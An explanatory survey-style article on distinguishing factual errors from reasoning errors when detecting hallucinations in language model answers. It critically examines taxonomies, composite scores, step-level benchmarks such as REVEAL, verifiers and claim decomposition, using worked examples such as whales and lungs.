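# Separating factual errors from reasoning errors when evaluating language model answers

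## Two kinds of error inside one hallucination score

A large language model learns from a very large body of text how passages tend to continue, and uses what it has learned to answer questions. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are right. A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is wrong or unsupported. Researchers have built many hallucination detectors, which are procedures that flag errors in an answer. Some are small classifiers trained on examples. Others are language model judges, which are language models prompted to assess another model's answer. Most detectors return a single hallucination score for the whole answer, either a number or a yes or no. According to Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, detectors that work from a model's uncertainty usually compute one value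 for each answer and flag every answer whose value is beyond a chosen threshold.

A user cannot tell from the flag alone whether an answer contains a factual error or a reasoning error. A factual error is a statement that conflicts with, or is not supported by, the world or the source the answer should rely on. A reasoning error is a step or conclusion that does not follow from what precedes it, or that contradicts another part of the same answer. Finding a factual error requires looking something up, while a reasoning error can be found by taking the premises as given and reading the answer.

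### One question, four answers

Take the question "Are whales mammals?" The right reply is yes, and all four of these answers reach it.

| | Answer | Premises | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Every animal with mammary glands is a mammal. Whales have mammary glands. So whales are mammals. | true | valid |
| False premise | Every animal that lives in the sea is a mammal. Whales live in the sea. So whales are mammals. | one false | valid |
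| Invalid inference | Every mammal has lungs. Whales have lungs. So whales are mammals. | true | invalid |
| Both faults | Every mammal lives in the sea. Whales live in the sea. So whales are mammals. | one false | invalid |

The opening sentence of the false-premise answer is false, since sharks are a counterexample. The inference is still valid, because if that sentence were true, the conclusion would have to be true. In the answer about lungs, every sentence is true, including the conclusion, so a fact-checker who went through them one by one would find nothing to correct. But the inference is invalid, because having lungs does not make an animal a mammal. With "crocodiles" in place of "whales", the same argument has true premises and a false conclusion.

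In the crocodile version, the premises are true but the reasoning step is faulty. A fact check would still catch the error because the conclusion is false. Bad reasoning is hardest to detect when its conclusion happens to be true.

Models can often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, which grading only the final answer does not detect. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, survey ways to judge the reasoning trace, the steps a model writes before its final answer (also called its chain of thought). They cite ProcessBench, a test set of mathematical solutions in which human annotators marked the errors, for the finding that invalid traces with correct answers reach 51.8% on one collection of olympiad-level problems. One explanation they give is shortcut reasoning, in which the model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes steps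 that do not support it.

### Where the taxonomies put bad reasoning

Early work on hallucination dealt with tasks such as summarisation, where the model has a source text. It divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) recount these categories in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* before proposing their own. Both early categories concern whether the source supports a statement, so neither covers faulty reasoning that connects true statements.

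Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. A factuality hallucination departs from the real world, either by contradicting it (Edison developed the first practical telephone) or by fabrication (the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out a "Parisian tiger"). A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, from the context the user supplied, or from the answer itself. They call this last kind logical inconsistency, and it includes conflict among the reasoning steps as well as conflict between the steps and the final answer. In their example a model has to solve 2x + 3 = 11. It correctly gets 2x = 8, divides both sides by 2, and announces x = 3. (The survey's running text gives the faulty result as x = 4, which is in fact the correct solution; the table of examples has the version that makes sense.)

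This scheme, which Kang and colleagues also adopt, does not separate factual errors from reasoning errors. Huang and colleagues count misreporting a document that the user supplied as a failure of faithfulness, but it is a factual error, because we catch it by comparing a statement with a source, as with the claim about Edison. They put logical inconsistency in the same class, although no source would reveal it. The class also includes answering a question that the user wanted translated, which is neither kind of error, since every statement in the answer may be true and every step valid.

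Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, make logical inconsistency a class of its own, next to factual and faithfulness hallucinations. Their verbal definition is broad and takes in omitted steps, drift from the topic and errors of reasoning generally. Their formula is much narrower. It breaks the response into propositions ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and counts the response as logically inconsistent when

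∃ εᵢ, εⱼ : εᵢ ⊕ εⱼ

where ⊕ means that two propositions are incompatible. The lungs answer contains no such pair. Its sentences are all true, so they cannot contradict one another, and the formula lets it through.

Li and colleagues have another category that seems to fit this case, "procedural hallucination", in which every statement in the response is true but the model got there by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. Oddly, they classify it as factual hallucination. Their formula again covers less than their definition, because it requires that no item in the training data support any of the statements. The training data presumably includes the fact that whales have lungs, so the lungs answer doesn't meet this formula either. A detector built from the two formulas would test for contradiction but not for inference.

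They give a useful example of a response with several faults. Asked for Joe Biden's achievements as president, a model writes that he took office in 2020 and then, under the heading of his record in office, credits him with a tariff policy "during Trump's term". The date is a factual error (he took office in January 2021), and the tariff sentence contradicts the stated subject. The response also never describes the achievements. We would need to measure how often factual and reasoning errors occur together in real answers.

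The criteria in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey fit the distinction better. A step is grounded if it is true according to the query, including any evidence supplied with it, and valid if it is correct as an inference. The criteria also include coherence, which is whether a step's preconditions appear in earlier steps, and utility, which is whether the step helps to reach the right answer. Their example is a step that gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died. The step is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955. It is also invalid if earlier steps put his birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

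### Four things called consistency

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from the word "consistency", which researchers use for at least four properties.

The weakest requirement is that no step contradicts another. Li and colleagues formalise this requirement, and all four whale answers meet it, including the one with both kinds of error.

A stricter property is that the earlier steps entail each new one, meaning that it must be true if they are. The sound answer and the false-premise answer have this property, and the two with an invalid inference lack it. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some evaluation methods require entailment while others require only the absence of contradiction, and that both are called validity. Researchers often use a natural language inference model to judge this, a neural network trained to sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral.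 Anything it labels neutral fails the strict test and passes the lax one, and the lungs argument belongs in that category.

Evaluators can also check whether the final answer matches the steps. A model asked whether whales are mammals can conclude in its steps that they are and then answer "No". This check applies the two properties above to the last line, since a final answer can contradict the steps or simply not follow from them. Some authors call this match "faithfulness". Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the same word is also used for whether the written steps accurately represent the process inside the model. Checking the logic of the text cannot determine whether they do.

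The fourth property, sample consistency, is agreement across several answers from the same model to the same question. Kang and colleagues' intuition is that inconsistent responses to one prompt indicate uncertainty. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark that compares six detection methods, measures consistency by splitting each response into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable fact. For every pair of responses, it divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims across both. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average of these fractions.

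Two copies of the lungs answer share every claim, so they score 0, which means no sign of hallucination. The four whale answers, treated as four samples, all reach the same conclusion, but their claims overlap by only 0.25 on average, which gives a score of 0.75. The score therefore depends heavily on whether one compares conclusions or whole arguments, but it doesn't depend on which argument is sound in either case.

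Only the first three properties concern logic. Sample consistency measures how often a model gives the same output when sampled repeatedly, and a model can repeat the same fallacy every time. It is easy to confuse with the logical properties because researchers use the same natural language inference models to test for both. These models can check a step against the earlier steps in one answer, or check whether two answers mean the same thing.

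### What a composite score loses

Cherif also proposes a single measure of answer quality, HalluScore, in which 1 is the best possible value:

HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × s^0.3 × (1 − f)^0.3

The factual error rate e is the share of claims that contradict verified facts. The fabrication rate f is the share of claims with no traceable source in the input or retrieved evidence. A third quantity, s, is the average similarity between the answer's sentences. To compute s, a program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences close in meaning, and compares the lists.

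The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which Cherif chose so that good values on some components could not mask a bad value on another. This protects only against faults that one of the components measures. The term s is supposed to capture internal consistency, but sentences on the same subject tend to be similar whether or not the last one follows from the rest. The lungs answer is about whales, mammals and lungs throughout, so its sentences are likely to be similar however bad its reasoning is.

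Assume a similarity of 0.9 and no fabrication. The lungs answer and the sound answer then both score 0.9^0.3, or about 0.97. One of the three claims in the false-premise answer is false, which lowers its score to about 0.82, and the answer with both faults gets the same score. (If the false claim also counted as fabricated, both would fall to 0.73.) The invalid inference doesn't lower the score in either case. A reader also can't tell what caused a score of 0.82, because an answer with no false claims and a sentence similarity of about 0.52 would get it too.

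To validate HalluScore, experts rated the overall quality of responses on a five-point scale, considering accuracy, coherence and fabrication. HalluScore correlated with their ratings at r = 0.41, compared with 0.36 for a plain average of its three components. Individually, the factual error rate correlated at 0.32, the fabrication rate at 0.28, and sentence similarity, the component meant to measure internal consistency, at only 0.21.

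These results are weak evidence, because a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings and the evaluation used just 24 questions. If each question supplied one data point, the 95% confidence interval for r would run from roughly 0.01 to 0.70, so the advantage of the composite over a plain average is quite uncertain. Cherif calls the correlation moderate and advises against using the score as the only monitor of a deployed system. The paper also lists reasoning failures, knowledge gaps and misread instructions as sources of hallucination, but no term in the formula measures reasoning failures.

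### Scoring the detectors

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two measures of a detector's success that recur in the experiments. It is the chance that the detector rates a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, but it is unstable on small test sets. Cherif used eight questions per domain, and the lowest AUROC in the benchmark, 0.0625, is the value a detector gets if four answers are faulty, four are sound, and it ranks only one of the sixteen possible pairs correctly.

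Balanced accuracy needs a threshold. It is the average of the share of faulty answers that the detector catches and the share of sound answers that it passes. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a detector catches nothing. If 10 answers in 100 are faulty, a detector that passes all of them has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

Both measures depend on what counts as faulty. When HalluScore is used as a detector on the four whale answers, with low scores treated as suspicious, its AUROC is 100% if "faulty" means containing a factual error, 50% (the same as guessing) if it means containing a reasoning error, and 83% if it means containing either. In most papers, 83% would pass for a respectable result. A threshold of 0.9 gives the same three figures for balanced accuracy. These four invented answers show that a detector can get a good pooled result without any ability to find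 reasoning errors. They cannot show how large the effect is in real data, where one kind of error may be far more common than the other.

### When two detectors are independent

Judging factual and reasoning errors separately requires two judgements. Calling these judgements "independent" can mean three things, and having one kind of independence does not guarantee the others.

Separating factual errors from reasoning errors can mean that annotators label each kind separately, so an answer may have either, both or neither. Lee and Hockenmaier mean something close to this when they call their criteria independent but not mutually exclusive.

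Checking for factual and reasoning errors separately can mean using different evidence for each. One detector compares statements with a source and ignores the argument, while the other assumes the premises are true and assesses the reasoning using only the answer. Separate labels don't ensure this separation, because a single language model judge could read the answer and the source together and give a score for each kind of error. An obviously false date might then lower the logic score too. Using separate evidence can also cause problems, since splitting an answer into atomic claims for the fact check can remove connecting words such as "so" that the logic check needs.

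Finally, it can refer to the detectors' mistakes, which may or may not fall on the same answers. This sense determines how error rates change when two detectors are used together. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, and the user treats a flag from either as an alarm. If the false alarms coincide, 10% of sound answers still trigger one. If they are statistically independent, the share is 19%, and if they never coincide, it is 20%. Overlap has the opposite effect on missed errors, making them more common. Among answers with both faults, two detectors that each miss 30% will together miss 30% if they fail on the same answers, but only 9% if their failures are statistically independent. When an answer has just one fault, only one detector has anything to find, so this overlap doesn't matter.

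Some evidence suggests that judging facts and judging logic are separate skills. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning traces, and found only a weak correlation between evaluators' performance on groundedness and on validity. A model built for natural language inference did well on groundedness but fell more than ten percentage points behind language model judges on validity. This is a good reason to use a different evaluator for each. But because the comparison is across evaluators, it doesn't show whether two well-chosen ones would misjudge the same answers. Testing that would require running both on one set of answers labeled for groundedness and validity, then counting the errors they share.

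## Labelling each reasoning step for factual support and for logic

REVEAL, the benchmark in that comparison, has the labels such a test needs. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people judge every step of a model's reasoning for factual support and for logic, as two separate tasks. The questions come from four collections: yes/no questions that depend on unstated knowledge, questions that link two facts from Wikipedia, questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and questions that call for an estimate, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models wrote the answers, and a program split each answer into sentences, each of which counts as one step.

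### Four questions about a step

Annotators decide up to four things about each step:

1. Is it relevant to the question? An irrelevant step doesn't count against the answer. There were few of these, since 98.6% of steps were relevant.
2. Does it introduce a fact, draw an inference, or both?
3. If it introduces a fact, does a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph fully support it, partly support it, contradict it, or fail to support it? Annotators read up to three paragraphs and stop when they find full support or a contradiction.
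4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps?

To check a fact, an annotator has to read one paragraph closely and ignore the rest of the answer, while checking an inference requires keeping the whole argument in mind. Jacovi and colleagues observed that the two can interfere with each other, so they designed tasks that different people could do independently. The annotator who judges the logic assumes that all the stated facts are true.

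In the logic task, a step is defined as correct if the previous steps entail it, but annotators were asked a looser question, whether the inference is "consistent with the previous steps". The lungs argument would pass that looser test. Most annotators probably applied the strict standard, since the answer options were worded in terms of correct and incorrect inferences.

### A question worked through the labels

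Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the logic task with the question of whether California or Texas has more people. The correct answer is California. The table lists the model's four steps, shortened, with the labels they would get if the retrieved paragraphs gave populations of about 29 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California.

| Step | Type | Factual support | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
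| 1. Texas has 39.53 million people. | fact | contradicted | |
| 2. California has 39.24 million people. | fact | full | |
| 3. So Texas has the bigger population. | inference | | correct |
| 4. So the answer is Texas. | inference | | correct |

Step 3 is false, but it passes the logic task because it follows from the two figures. The only fault is the population given for Texas, and a user who corrected that number could redo the comparison and get the right answer.

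Suppose the model had instead written "So California has the bigger population" in step 3 and "So the answer is California" in step 4. The figures in steps 1 and 2 imply the opposite, so step 3 would be an invalid inference and the trace would contain both kinds of error. Its final answer would still be right, so someone grading only final answers would fail the original trace and pass this worse one. Someone giving each whole trace a single verdict would mark both "incorrect".

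### Steps after a logical error

In the altered trace, step 4 gets no logic label because REVEAL leaves correctness undefined for a logical step that comes after a logically incorrect one. "So the answer is California" could be called correct because it follows from step 3, or incorrect because step 3 had no support and so nothing in the trace establishes the answer. An invalid inference in an earlier step was a likely cause of confusion for about 29% of the 52 logical steps on which annotators agreed least.

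Another rule is possible. Annotators already assume that false facts are true to judge what follows, and they could do the same with an invalid conclusion, which would make Step 4 correct.

Leaving these steps out affects the counts. The main part of REVEAL has 1,250 labelled logical steps, of which 1,063 are correct, leaving 187 incorrect. The share of answers with a logical error is 18.5%, or about 185 of 1,002. So there is almost exactly one incorrect step per faulty answer, as one would expect if labelling stops at the first. The data can show how often reasoning first goes wrong, but not how many invalid inferences a trace contains. (The 187 are 15% of the labelled steps. Elsewhere the paper puts the share of correct logical steps at 87.5%, and at 80% in the verifier tests, so it seems to count eligible steps in more than one way.)

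No such rule applies to factual errors, so an answer can have several of them but usually only one logical error. Comparing the number of faulty steps of each kind would therefore understate the logical errors. Counting the answers with at least one factual error, and separately those with at least one logical error, avoids this problem.

### How well people agree

Thirteen annotators did most of the labelling, with five judgements per item, and each step took five to ten minutes. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.67. Agreement was also a problem for the earlier ROSCOE data.

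Jacovi and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the dataset. If fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on any one label for a step, the whole answer went into a set of borderline cases.

| | Agreed set | Borderline set |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 704 | 205 |
| Answers | 1,002 | 224 |
| Steps | 3,360 | 847 |
| Steps that introduce a fact | 1,979 | 485 |
| Labelled logical steps | 1,250 | 306 |

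The borderline set holds 18% of the answers. Disputes over facts were often about how much world knowledge an annotator may bring to the paragraph, or about whether a step had partial support or none. The population example could easily cause such a dispute, because a paragraph with a census figure from another year would have a slightly different number for California. Disputes over logic most often involved a calculation or unit conversion. All the verifier scores below come from the agreed set, so they describe performance on the answers that people found easier to judge.

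Agreement was higher in *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), where people labelled 2,044 steps in 437 traces, chosen because language model judges had disagreed about them. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.82 for whether a step is faithful to the source text and 0.75 for the type of error. Differences in the task probably helped. The models had the source passages when they answered, whereas REVEAL's paragraphs were retrieved afterwards. The main label had two values instead of four, and annotators could reject unsuitable traces before labelling them.

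GRACE separates the two kinds of error less thoroughly than REVEAL. It has four types of inference error for logic exam questions and four types of grounding error for questions about linked Wikipedia passages. Pham and colleagues divided them this way because at least 97% of the errors in each collection were of the expected kind when a language model critiqued a large sample of steps. But this means an invalid inference in a Wikipedia question must be labelled a "groundedness violation", a category that also includes invented facts.

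### Checking facts and checking logic, side by side

Jacovi and colleagues tested six verifiers. Four were general language models prompted with worked examples. The other two were FacTool, a fact-checking program built on GPT-3, and a T5 natural language inference model with 11 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the verifier's picks for a class that are right) and recall (the share of the class's members that it finds).

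| Verifier | Facts | Logic | Whole trace, one decision | Whole trace, from step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| T5 | 88.4 | 47.3 | | |
| FacTool | 71.1 | | | |

Every verifier that did both tasks scored 6 to 41 points lower on logic than on factual support. There were four correct inferences for each incorrect one, so a verifier that called everything correct would score 44.4. T5 scored 47.3, which is barely better, and it tended to call correct inferences incorrect. The prompted models had the opposite bias, approving most inferences, and their F1 on the incorrect ones ranged from 32 for GPT-3 to 65 for PaLM 2.

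The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are little guide to what current ones can do. The ranking of the two tasks also depends partly on how the test was set up. For facts, the verifier received the relevant paragraph and only had to decide whether it fully supported the step. When it also had to distinguish contradiction from missing support, all four prompted models scored below their own results on logic, with PaLM 2 at 70.7. Scores are generally lower with three classes than with two, so this doesn't reverse the finding, but it suggests that checking facts was easier in this test partly because the question was simpler.

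### What a verdict on the whole trace hides

By REVEAL's labels, only 200 of the 1,002 answers have no fault. Of all the answers, 77.3% have at least one fact without full support, and 18.5% have an invalid inference. So of the 802 faulty answers, about 158 must have both faults, 617 only a factual one and 27 only a logical one.

A perfect fact-checker would therefore flag 97% of the faulty answers, and a perfect logic checker would add only 27 more. Checking the logic seems hardly worthwhile if the aim is only to separate faulty answers from sound ones. The 158 matter more to someone repairing an answer, because correcting the facts would leave the invalid inference in place.

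The 77.3% is also inflated. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 steps labelled unsupported by hand and found that only 19 were false. The other 21 were true, but the retrieved paragraphs didn't establish them. For example, annotators marked the claim that Deborah Estrin belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery as unsupported because verifying it required knowing what "ACM" stands for. With better evidence, some of the 158 answers would have only a logical error, which a fact-checker would miss.

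The last two columns of the table compare two ways of judging a whole trace. A model can read the whole trace and give one decision, or it can judge each step for type, support and logic, with the trace counted as faulty if any step fails. The second method scored 13 to 36 points higher. This is weaker evidence for judging facts and logic separately than it appears, because the second method also divided the trace into steps. A model asked for a single overall verdict on each step might have gained nearly as much. GPT-3 scored 71.9 with the second method although it was poor at finding invalid inferences, which suggests that its score came mostly from its fact checks.

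Checking every step gives a verifier that flags errors too readily several chances to reject a good answer, and these false alarms lower its score on sound traces. A verifier that passed every trace would have an F1 of 33 on the sound ones. Judging step by step, PaLM 2 scored 65 and GPT-3 scored 57, but Flan-PaLM scored 32 and Flan-UL2 scored 29, both below that baseline.

Faulty steps can lead to correct answers outside mathematics too. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer (47.3% for the logic exams and 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions). Because the researchers selected traces that were hard to judge, these figures may not hold for ordinary output.

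### Steps that mix fact and inference

A reasoning step can both state a fact and draw an inference, as in "Texas has 39.53 million people, so it is bigger than California." REVEAL labels such a step twice, once for the fact and once for the logic. The annotator judging one part assumes the other is correct.

Only about 1% of REVEAL's steps are of this kind. The models followed examples in short, simple sentences, and ordinary prose surely mixes the two more often. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that longer sentences would first need to be split into separate claims.

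Verifiers also have to recognise the type of a step before they can apply the right check, and all of them scored below 65 on that task, including PaLM 2 at 64.1. These scores may understate the verifiers' ability because they average over three classes. A verifier that sorted facts and inferences perfectly but never recognised a mixed step would score only 67.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, split each step into a premise and a conclusion and judge both, rather than sorting steps by type. They use 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants, altered so that the familiar solution no longer works. In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room with a raging fire in a fireplace, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The fire is the safe choice because it is in a fireplace. Several models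 chose the lions, reasoning that they would be dead after three days without food. That premise is false, but the conclusion that the lions are harmless follows from it.

Four categories combine right or wrong premises with right or wrong conclusions, and a fifth covers steps that only restate something. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 50 traces, ten from each of five open models.

| Premise | Conclusion | Category | Share of steps, by model |
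|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | logically sound | 46–51% |
| right | wrong | deductive failure | 25–35% together with compounded failure |
| wrong | wrong | compounded failure | (included above) |
| wrong | right | fortuitous correctness | under 6% |
| none drawn | none drawn | declarative statement | 17–19% |

Roughly a quarter to a third of steps therefore had a wrong conclusion. The combined figure mixes right and wrong premises, so the share of wrong premises is known only to be below about 41%. These percentages are based on little data, since LLaMA's traces with wrong answers averaged five steps, and ten of them would contain only about 50.

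The categories also don't match the distinction between factual and reasoning errors as well as they seem to. The most common premise error, at 24–27%, is "insufficient evidence", which is a reasoning error because the premise is correct but too weak to support the conclusion. Conversely, over a third of the wrong conclusions are "consequential errors", where the conclusion is wrong because the premise was, so the inference itself may be valid. (The paper prints the range as 5–38%, but the other two types leave at least 33% for this one.)

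Under the definitions given to human annotators, the step in the lion answer is a compounded failure, because a wrong premise has led to a wrong conclusion. In the automated version, GPT-4o is instead prompted to assume the premise is true and judge whether the conclusion follows. It does follow, so the same step is labelled fortuitous correctness, even though its conclusion is wrong. This mismatch may help explain why the automated labels agreed with the human ones only 71% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another about 91% of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance.

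Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also treat steps after an error differently from REVEAL. If a step uses a faulty conclusion from an earlier one, annotators mark its premise as a "cascading error", so a single mistake can be counted several times. Cascading errors make up 17–20% of premise errors.

### Correcting a step before the next one

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses step labels to correct reasoning as it is generated. A language model answers a question from ten supplied passages, writing one step at a time. The prompt requires each step to extract one fact from one passage or make one inference from earlier steps, never both. A separate verifier checks each step and, if it finds an error, returns an explanation of the problem and instructions for what to do instead. By default, the model can retry up to three times. Later steps usually build on approved ones, so evaluators rarely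 have to decide how to label steps that follow an error.

The verifier, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, first checks whether the step is useful. It flags steps that are off-topic, repeat something, do no work, or come after the answer is already available. If the step passes, the next check depends on its type:

- For a factual step, the verifier looks for a contradiction with the passages, then for missing support, then for a claim that information is absent when a passage contains it, and finally for a fact used too early.
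- For a logical step, it checks whether the calculation, comparison or inference is valid.

A separate check compares the final answer with the steps before it. In each case the verifier reports only the first error it finds.

One of their examples asks whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model confused Lake Eden with a hamlet called Eden and wrote that the lake is in New York. When the model checked this step, it approved the mistake. The trained verifier found the passage that puts Lake Eden in Alberta and reported a contradiction.

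Some of the flagged errors are neither factual nor logical. In one example, the model gives a director's date of death before establishing that he directed the film. The date is true and the passage supports it, but the verifier flags it as "premature attribution", one of the four factual error types. The usefulness checks catch even more steps of this sort. They account for 64.1% of all detected errors, and the rest involve facts, logic or final answers. The order of the checks raises the usefulness share, because a step that is both repetitive and false counts only as repetitive. The first three steps contain 59.0% of detected errors. All these figures include any false alarms by the verifier.

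Average accuracy across five models and 3,000 questions rose from 76.7% with no verification to 85.6% with SAFE. When the models checked their own steps, it fell slightly, to 75.2%. The language model that graded the answers had also produced the verifier's training data, which could have favoured SAFE, but the gain was even larger, about 12 points, with a different grader. For two stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the gain was about 3 points on 300 questions, or about ten more correct answers each. Answer accuracy reflects both the benefit of correct flags and the harm from false ones, so it doesn't show how often the verifier rejected a good step.

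Kwon and colleagues tested what each kind of check contributes by removing one category of error at a time from the verifier's training and measuring accuracy again with three models. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 2.6 points without the factual errors, 1.0 to 2.5 without the usefulness errors, and 0.7 to 1.3 without the logical errors. Logic made the smallest difference, though many of these questions need only a simple comparison once the facts are known. Accuracy dropped for all three models, but with 3,000 questions, sampling error alone can produce a difference of about one point.

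## Checking facts and logic separately in answers based on retrieved documents

REVEAL and SAFE deal with reasoning that a model writes out step by step, but many systems give their users ordinary prose. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. Evaluators usually check such an answer by splitting it into atomic claims, comparing each claim with a source, and combining the verdicts. FActScore, a widely used measure of this kind, is the share of claims that the source supports, so an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 90%.

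### Claim-by-claim checking in HallDetect

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe HallDetect, a recent detector that runs on one consumer graphics card. A small language model copies up to ten claims out of the answer word for word, even if they look wrong. A program then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages, from the whole document down to a sentence or so. A natural language inference model compares every claim with every passage, and each claim gets a score:

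score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. In their worked example, the source is an article about a city's transit plan, which the mayor supports. The article never mentions parking. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

| Claim in the answer | Entailment | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved $4.2 million for a light-rail extension. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
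| The mayor opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

HallDetect calculates an answer's hallucination score as 1 minus the geometric mean of its claim scores, and flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or above. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets the mean to 0, so the answer gets the worst possible score, 1, even if the source supports every other claim.

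This rule is stricter than Oukelmoun and colleagues describe. They say that one confidently contradicted claim flags the response, but the parking claim would trigger the rule alone with a contradiction probability of only 0.21. Oddly, a claim that scores just above zero can have much less effect on the result. If nine claims score 0.89 and a tenth, unsupported one scores 0.01, the hallucination score is about 0.43 and the answer passes.

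HallDetect caught 96–100% of faulty news summaries, depending on which model extracted the claims. Its inference model caught only 52% when it compared the whole summary with the whole article. But HallDetect's precision was lower, at 58–64% compared with 83%, so roughly four in ten of the summaries it flagged were sound. On dialogue summaries, nearly four in five flags were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept these false alarms because they designed HallDetect for auditing, where they consider a missed hallucination worse than a false alarm. They also note that the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from splitting the answer, since HallDetect splits the source as well.

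### What splitting an answer removes

Suppose a retrieved page reports that attendance at a clinic rose in January, after a new bus route opened, and that the clinic extended its opening hours in March. A model answers:

> The clinic extended its opening hours. As a result, attendance rose.

Splitting this answer into atomic claims gives "The clinic extended its opening hours" and "Attendance rose". The page supports both, so the FActScore is 100%. If each claim scored 0.9 in HallDetect, the hallucination score would be 0.1. The mistake is in the words "As a result", which neither claim contains. HallDetect might keep these words because it copies text verbatim, but they would have nothing to refer to once the sentence was separated from the one before it.

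Words for order and scope can disappear in the same way. "Attendance rose before the hours changed" and "Attendance rose after the hours changed" both reduce to the claims that attendance rose and that the hours changed. "Attendance rose, but only at weekends" can end up as "Attendance rose".

Checking claims one at a time can miss both factual and reasoning errors in the connections between claims. In the clinic answer, "As a result" reports a cause, but the page gives a different one, so this is a factual error about how two events are related. If the model had written "The clinic extended its hours, so attendance must have risen", that would be a reasoning error, because the conclusion doesn't follow.

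It isn't clear how much damage splitting does in practice. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found that FActScore depends on the method of splitting, because mistakes made during the split count against the model that wrote the answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees decomposition will preserve a claim's truth. By contrast, *VetScore* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system for veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 decomposed segments that found problems in only 11, most of them minor. Correcting them changed the score by an average of 0.006 across the 120 segments. The review compared each segment only with its own claims, so it would probably have missed a connection lost between two segments.

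### Nine types of error

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Face4RAG*, built a Chinese-language test set to find out which errors such checkers miss. They sorted the errors into three classes and nine types, based on reading comprehension questions in China's college entrance examination that ask candidates to judge whether statements agree with a text. The examples below are shortened from theirs, except in the first row, which gives the definition instead.

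| Class | Type | Source | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | untraceable content | (any text) | something the source doesn't contain, even if true |
| Knowledge error | contradiction | Energy drinks relieve fatigue. | They cause fatigue. |
| | entity inversion | Silkworms take 25–32 days to cocoon, then spend 15–18 as pupae. | The two periods change places. |
| | conflation | Some sunscreen chemicals reflect light and others absorb it. | Both kinds do both. |
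| | conceptual substitution | People care about a balanced diet. | People care about the "organic quality" of their diet. |
| Logical fallacy | overgeneralisation | The spiders we see come out at night. | The insects we see come out at night. |
| | causal confusion | Big data spread as information technology developed. | The spread of big data made information technology develop. |
| | sufficient and necessary conditions confused | A scholarship requires good grades, good character and social practice. | Good grades and good character are enough. |
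| | false inclusion | Exercise improves heart and lung capacity, and also muscle endurance. | Muscle endurance is an example of heart and lung capacity. |

Most of these "logical fallacies" are factual errors in the sense used so far, since we find them by comparing a statement with a source. The sentence about insects draws no inference. Xu and colleagues define a logical fallacy as a statement that lacks logical support or has a logical relation that conflicts with the reference, and their examples are all misreported relations. The scholarship example comes closest to an invalid inference. It treats a necessary condition as sufficient, as does the argument that whales are mammals because they have lungs.

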